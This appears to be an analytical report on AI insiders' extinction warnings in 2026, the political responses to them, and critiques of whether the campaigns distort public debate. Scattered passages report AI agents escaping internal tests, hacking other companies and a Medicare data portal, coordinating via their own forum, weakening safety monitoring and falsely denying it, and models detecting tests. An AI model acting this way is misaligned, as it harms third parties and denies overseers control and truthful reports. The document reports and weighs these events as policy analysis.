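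These sources also relied on anonymity for protection, because SB 53 does not cover disclosures to the press. A covered employee who saw a model deceive its monitors might have been safer reporting it to the Attorney General.

### What politicians and companies did

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | Anthropic calls for an option to slow or pause frontier development |
| July | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose that models escaped internal tests; more than 1,100 staff sign a letter on pacing AI |
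| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay on pacing |
| 14 September | Trump calls fears that AI will destroy humanity a "hoax" |
| 15 September | Axios reports that two senators are pressing for a vote on AI evaluations |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models |
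| Around the start of October | AI companies agree to voluntary safety principles |
| 24 November | Mills publishes the anonymous warnings |
| 30 November | Amodei announces a delay to Anthropic's next model |

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed their leaders for a vote on an existing bill that would create a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, lists other efforts from the same week. A Republican and a Democrat in the House were founding a caucus for small AI businesses that would also work on federal rules. Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bipartisan bill to require a "kill switch" that would let a person shut down an AI system. He also privately proposed a select committee on AI if Democrats won the House, which they did in November.

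Senator Bernie Sanders responded to Coxon by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. He and Representative Greg Casar introduced it later in September. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law.

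House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before its six-week recess, which lasted until after the election. He said Congress should "not smother American innovation". By 9 October, Congress had passed no law regulating AI.

The White House settled for a voluntary accord, which six companies signed, according to a headline in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026). 商傳媒 reports that the principles included independent audits but specified no consequences for companies that ignored them. If an auditor found that a company had skipped a test, the company could therefore still legally release the model, unless a state law such as SB 53 applied.

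The companies' own pauses had more immediate effects. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September after a research model gained limited internet access. It resumed 11 days later without live internet access for frontier training. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

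### How much the warnings caused

The summer's security incidents are the most obvious alternative explanation. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes how models from both companies escaped internal tests and hacked other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to NV, OpenAI's agents set up their own messaging forum while they tried to get past Hugging Face's defences. Anthropic and Meta later reported similar attacks. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some evaluations that summer, weeks before Coxon resigned.

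Incidents also explain some of what followed. OpenAI's September pause came after a new breach of its own rules on internet access, which would have needed a response even if Coxon had posted nothing. In the letter that Solender obtained, Hawley and Blumenthal relied on incidents rather than Coxon's warning, writing that "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about the harm such agents could do.

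The timing in Congress fits the resignation better than the escapes. The escapes became public in July, but Solender dates several new bipartisan efforts to the week after Coxon and his colleagues spoke out. Politicians may cite an incident because it is easier to defend than a forecast, even if the forecast got their attention. Sanders cited the insiders, saying that "the very people building this technology" admitted it could threaten humanity. But paddo notes that Sanders was already drafting his bill, so Coxon may have affected the timing of its announcement more than its contents.

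Chief executives had also called for a slowdown before the resignation. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* records that by June Anthropic had asked for the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Trump's "hoax" post on 14 September began by asking when the leaders of any industry had called for regulation that could ruin them, so he was answering the executives at least as much as Coxon. The executives' support may also have made the voluntary accord easy to reach, since the accord committed them to little beyond what several had already said they wanted.

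The executives and their employees also influenced one another, so their effects are hard to separate. Amodei discussed Coxon by name on television and published his essay four days after the resignation, though he may well have started writing it before then. Some Anthropic co-founders had signed the July letter alongside more junior staff.

Sharma's resignation in February came before the escapes and reached a small audience. The escapes in July led companies to pause some of their work, but Congress did little. When Coxon resigned in September, people could interpret his warning in light of two months of alarming news, and his colleagues and chief executive backed much of what he said. The incidents probably made his warning credible, and the warning probably gave politicians an occasion to act on the incidents. This is an informed guess based on only three events.

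There is less evidence that the November report changed anything. Anthropic's spokesperson mentioned a delay to the training of a recent model when replying to Mills. If that was the delay Amodei announced six days later, the company had decided on it before the article appeared. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Worried employees could still have influenced the decision in private before any of them spoke to a reporter.

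The six-week delay itself may achieve little. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that Kokotajlo leads, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues during that time, and Anthropic's competitors have not promised to wait.

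## The argument that the campaigns distort public debate

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 drew a huge audience to AI risk, and critics from opposing camps complained that people like him were misleading it. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes many competing factions rather than two sides. It pictures both Timnit Gebru, the AI ethics researcher who left Google after a dispute over her paper, and David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI. Many ethics researchers say that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI already does. Sacks says such talk leads to rules that hurt start-ups. A person could accept either complaint and reject the other, so each needs its own evidence.

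### Extinction and present harms

In 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (quoted in a reply, *Big bang, low bar*). Emily Bender, who wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper with Gebru and others, made a similar case that year with Alex Hanna. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) argues that framing AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons, while technology executives get very rich.

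Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether this happens to individual readers. Between February and June 2024, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the style would be the same for every topic. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how much they would matter.

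The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms:

| Rating of present harms after reading about extinction | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first experiment) | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second experiment) | +0.07 |
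| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second experiment) | +0.11 |

The fall of 0.42 is what the critics would predict, but it narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the third experiment. The published p-value for the third experiment implies a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for the effect, so a fall as large as the earlier one looks unlikely in that group. However, half the participants in the second experiment were British and everyone in the third was American, so an effect in Britain remains possible.

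People in the third experiment also rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concludes that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, but five headlines are much less exposure than years of news. Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through Prolific, a website that finds people for research, and balanced the sample only for ideology and gender. Participants could also give every danger a high rating, whereas editors have limited front-page space and legislative committees can hold only so many hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, notes that the experiments leave open whether extinction warnings affect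 funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

California's SB 53 gives this institutional version of the argument some support, because the dangers it lets safety employees report exclude deaths that happen one at a time. Legislators who had started from everyday harms would probably have defined those dangers differently. But nobody has shown that legislators would otherwise have passed a law about everyday harms, and SB 53 also lets any employee report breaches of the duties it created.

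Present harms also remain a political issue. A month after Coxon resigned, a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found concern about jobs in both parties, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). In November, almost every local ballot measure on data centres went against the industry. Testing the institutional claim properly would require counting hearings, grants and news articles about each kind of harm before and after September 2026.

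### Warnings as advertising

A warning that a product could end the world implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that technology companies have cultivated a myth of men whose genius makes their inventions dangerous. Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, finds it bizarre that an industry calls AI essential and inevitable while saying it might exterminate everyone.

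If the warnings were mainly advertising, companies should welcome employees repeating them. Anthropic's treatment of Evan Hubinger, who put the chance of extinction above 10% while working there, is compatible with this. But before May 2024, OpenAI threatened to take vested equity from departing staff unless they promised not to criticise it, which is evidence against the advertising explanation. So is Coxon's decision to give up equity that would have gained value if his warning had impressed investors.

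The warnings have not made the companies popular with the public either. In September 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted independent safety standards even if they slowed development. Polls of the general public cannot rule out that investors and generals may react differently, since someone deciding whether to buy shares could take "dangerously powerful" as a reason to buy.

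So the advertising claim is more plausible for executives who are raising money than for employees who have left. Even an executive may believe a warning that helps him sell shares. Comparing what he tells investors with what he tells colleagues would be useful. If Coxon is right that executives express more fear in private than to the press, that is the opposite of what one would expect from a sales pitch.

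### Rules that burden rivals

In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that companies bend regulation to serve their own interests. Sacks was responding to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and he blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was harming start-ups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan 2025) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also rejected the charge and that the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company.

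The strategy Sacks described could work, because many regulatory costs are no lower for smaller companies. Suppose a safety rule costs every developer $5 million a year. That would be 0.05% of revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion a year, but 10% for a start-up that brings in $50 million.

But SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, requires a safety framework only from frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Its heaviest duties fall on companies like Anthropic and not on start-ups below that threshold, so the law is poor evidence of a plan to crush small rivals. Sacks has a better point about the number of state laws, because a growing company must track different duties in California, New York and Illinois. He is also a venture capitalist, so light regulation of start-ups suits his interests.

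*Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid* (Ahmed, 2026) makes a similar accusation from outside government, that AI firms use unproven extinction warnings to justify restricting smaller competitors. How far this is true depends on the rule. A ban on anyone improving their models would keep today's leaders in front, while a limit on only the most advanced models would let competitors catch up. A bill's thresholds are therefore a useful thing to examine, and they are easier to check than its supporters' motives. The large companies also don't all want the same thing, since OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has helped fund the main political network for light regulation.

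### A few donors

In November 2025, Sacks made the broader charge that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with extinction risk. She traces more than $1 billion to a small circle of donors associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time. The donors include Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried. Weiss-Blatt calls the result "top down" rather than grassroots.

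Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, adds that people in this network planned a campaign to win public support for a government-ordered slowdown, working through political committees, philanthropies, research groups and advocacy groups. Coordination is normal in politics and does not make a message false, but outsiders can easily overestimate how many people reached a conclusion independently. If 30 groups sign a letter and one donor provides most of the funding for 20 of them, a legislator should not count the signatures as 30 separate judgements.

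The claim that donors created the public's fear is much weaker. Sacks pointed to polling in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. China and the United States differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show what the donations did. Sacks would need to show that Americans' opinion of AI worsened as the money arrived, and that it worsened among the people the campaigns reached.

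Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs rather than the dangers the billionaires discuss. Later polling largely supports him. In the October 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, more Americans saw AI as a threat to workers than thought it might escape control. If the donors had bought public opinion, extinction would probably be the top concern. Some of their money also pays for technical research rather than publicity.

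Funding can also give these groups a reason to be too gentle with AI companies, which is the opposite of what Sacks fears. Moskovitz's foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), funds Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant, and that the next wave of such funding depends on AI companies selling shares to the public. Safety groups could then benefit financially from the success of an industry they criticise.

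### Resignations as news

Ball thinks it odd that a junior researcher's resignation set off a political scramble, since philosophers and scientists had been giving the same warning for years. He complains that journalists hardly asked how Coxon and Hubinger knew what they claimed. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate of 10% was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." It would have been more useful to ask how anyone arrives at such a figure. Ball quotes Bender's objection to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

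In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) accepts that Coxon was sincere but argues that he belonged to an organised movement worried about extinction before he joined either company. If so, his fear is weaker evidence about what goes on inside them, because he may simply have kept the view he arrived with. A researcher who became frightened only after joining would probably have learned something there.

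These are fair criticisms of the coverage, but they apply mostly to the forecast of extinction. Coxon's statement that models recognise when people are testing them comes from his work, and regulators can check it whatever he believed beforehand. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, goes too far in saying that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators because most of their predictions have been wrong. A bad forecaster can still report a test result accurately. The direction of the errors also matters, because someone who underestimated the pace of progress was too calm about it.

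There is little research on whether the press gives such warnings too much space. Hoes and Gilardi, citing a 2023 study of British headlines by Roe and Perkins, observe that alarmist coverage of AI often takes up extinction themes. Johnston (2026) reports in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that polling by Blue Rose Research suggested the attention people give AI rose more in one week that September than in the previous year. The polling is evidence that the episode attracted attention, but it does not measure how much attention the episode deserved.

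### Panic and disbelief

Americans' wish for slower AI development and independent standards is a fairly moderate response to warnings of extinction. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow its development but not stop it. Tangermann (2026), in *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI*, describes an October survey in which fear of AI ranked above fear of a loved one becoming seriously ill or dying. This is weaker evidence of panic than it first appears, because people may report less fear of a familiar danger than of a new one, and a ranking is a poor guide to what they would do.

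Critics could also argue that people stop listening when the predicted disaster never arrives. Some of this would happen even if the warnings were accurate. Suppose insiders warn about five separate events and correctly give each a 10% chance of causing a disaster. There is a 59% chance that none does, and the public may then conclude that the insiders were wrong every time.

Polls so far show little sign of such fatigue. YouGov found that concern about AI ending humanity has risen among liberals since 2023 and held almost steady among conservatives, when it should have fallen if repeated alarms were making people disbelieve them. The split does suggest that the subject is becoming partisan, which might make half the country harder to persuade if better evidence appeared.

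Extinction may be too remote to make most people act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raised more concern than messages about extinction, and argued that extinction campaigns had not produced lasting mobilisation. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot relate extinction to their own lives. They work for organisations that take part in AI policy and campaigning, and they wrote before the surge of attention in 2026. If a group follows their advice and talks to voters about jobs because the topic polls well, honesty requires it to also tell those voters that it is asking legislators to ban superintelligence.

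Campaigners can also lose credibility by sounding too certain. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, criticises two works from 2025, the scenario *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, for treating the destruction or obsolescence of humanity within a decade as almost certain. This is unfair to *AI 2027*, because people remain in control in one of its two endings. But the general criticism is sound, because the argument for extinction holds only if AI rapidly improves itself, becomes superintelligent and turns out to have lethal goals.

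If a reader gives each of the three steps a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones happen, the whole sequence has a 12.5% chance. That is far from certain, but higher than the 10% that alarmed the *Newsnight* presenter. Critics often refute the claim that doom is nearly certain and then write as if they had shown the risk to be negligible. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) distinguishes AI safety from AI doom, which is useful as long as nobody uses the distinction to ignore the probabilities between negligible and nearly certain.

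### How earlier warnings turned out

Some insider warnings from 2024 and 2025 are now old enough to compare with what companies later disclosed or conceded.

| Warning | What emerged later | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner: OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies (public in 2024) | A hacker had stolen details from staff discussions in 2023, and OpenAI had not told the public | Partly true; the hacker was apparently not a foreign spy |
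| OpenAI staff: the company rushed GPT-4o's safety tests (2024) | OpenAI conceded that the launch was stressful but denied cutting corners | Disputed |
| The Right to Warn letter: companies cannot be relied on to share what they know about risks (2024) | OpenAI published many cases of agents misbehaving, some of them months late | Largely true |
| The same letter: people could lose control of autonomous AI, perhaps fatally for humanity (2024) | Models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped internal tests in 2026 | True on a small scale; extinction is untestable |
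| Former OpenAI employees: the non-profit would lose control of the company (April 2025) | OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would keep control | Did not happen as described |

OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), and most dated from May or June. One agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not hear of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the cases, but the signers of the Right to Warn letter had said to expect this kind of delay from companies with only weak duties to inform governments.

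Two more cases came closer to what people mean by losing control. On 20 October, OpenAI described agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Insiders were right that such failures could happen outside science fiction, but none of these cases shows that AI will one day kill everyone.

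The accuracy of the former employees' warning about the non-profit is hard to judge because OpenAI changed its plan soon after their letter. A warning that persuades a company to change course will look false afterwards, so counting it as a failure would penalise the most successful kind of whistleblowing.

Warnings about existing practices have a better record than forecasts, most of which are for dates that have not yet arrived. Aschenbrenner's planning document, for instance, mentioned human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. The warnings considered here are also famous ones, and newspapers are more likely to revisit a warning that came true. A fairer assessment would include every warning that insiders made in those years and every reassurance from their employers.

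### Distortion from the industry's side

Companies can mislead the public by withholding information. OpenAI's exit agreements had that effect until May 2024, and the public learned only in 2026 that Mira Murati had doubted what Altman told her about a safety review. People following the debate in those years heard from too few critics with first-hand knowledge, so the alarm about safety may have seemed less well founded than it was.

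The industry's allies also campaign. Johnston collected over 10,000 posts on X attacking AI safety advocates and found that the attacks rose sharply after Coxon resigned. Many came from accounts linked to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and political groups such as Leading the Future. He acknowledges that safety groups are well funded too, and that some frequent posters had no known industry ties. He used keywords to search for hostile posts, so his data can't be used to estimate what share of the whole discussion was hostile. The Midas Project, the advocacy group behind his publication, also takes a side in the debate.

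Secret payments are more troubling than open campaigning because readers can't allow for funding they don't know about, as they can when they know that Moskovitz funds a group. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reports that more than 80 influencers were probably paid to promote articles that mostly favoured the AI industry, including attacks on "AI doomers". Most of their posts did not mention payment, so readers could have taken them for the influencers' honest opinions. One post that did disclose payment named Build American AI, a group connected to Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The report comes from the same advocacy publication and the payments are partly an inference, but they would be a clearer deception than anything Wang alleges against effective altruists.

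According to Gage's figures, committees that favour regulation outspent their opponents in the 2026 elections, so this is not a contest between a rich industry and penniless campaigners. The bigger imbalance is in information. A company can publish its records if a campaigner exaggerates what a model did in a test, but a campaigner usually has nothing to publish if the company understates it.

### One standard for both sides

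Arguments about AI risk quickly become arguments about character. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable", while Sacks accuses his opponents of spreading propaganda. A person's motives are a reason to check their claim carefully, but they cannot settle whether it is true, because almost everyone who knows much about frontier AI has money, a career or a cause at stake.

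The title of *Big bang, low bar* suggests a better starting point: the larger the possible harm, the less evidence people should need before they look into it. They should need more evidence to impose large burdens on others than to investigate. A handful of dangerous test runs is enough to justify another round of tests, which might delay a release by a few weeks, but not a worldwide ban on training new models.

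Speakers on both sides should also say whether they saw something themselves, heard it from a colleague or are making a forecast. Someone who gives a 10% chance of extinction should explain where the number comes from and what would lower it, and someone who calls the danger a hoax should explain what would make them think it more likely. Both sides should disclose their funders and any shares they own, and correct their mistakes as prominently as they made them.

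Companies hold the records, so they should also show the evidence for their claims. When Anthropic tells a broadcaster that it has some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, it should say which tests support the claim and let an independent reviewer see the results. It can withhold details that would help someone build a weapon. If it refuses even a confidential review, the public has no more reason to trust its reassurance than to trust an anonymous employee's fear.
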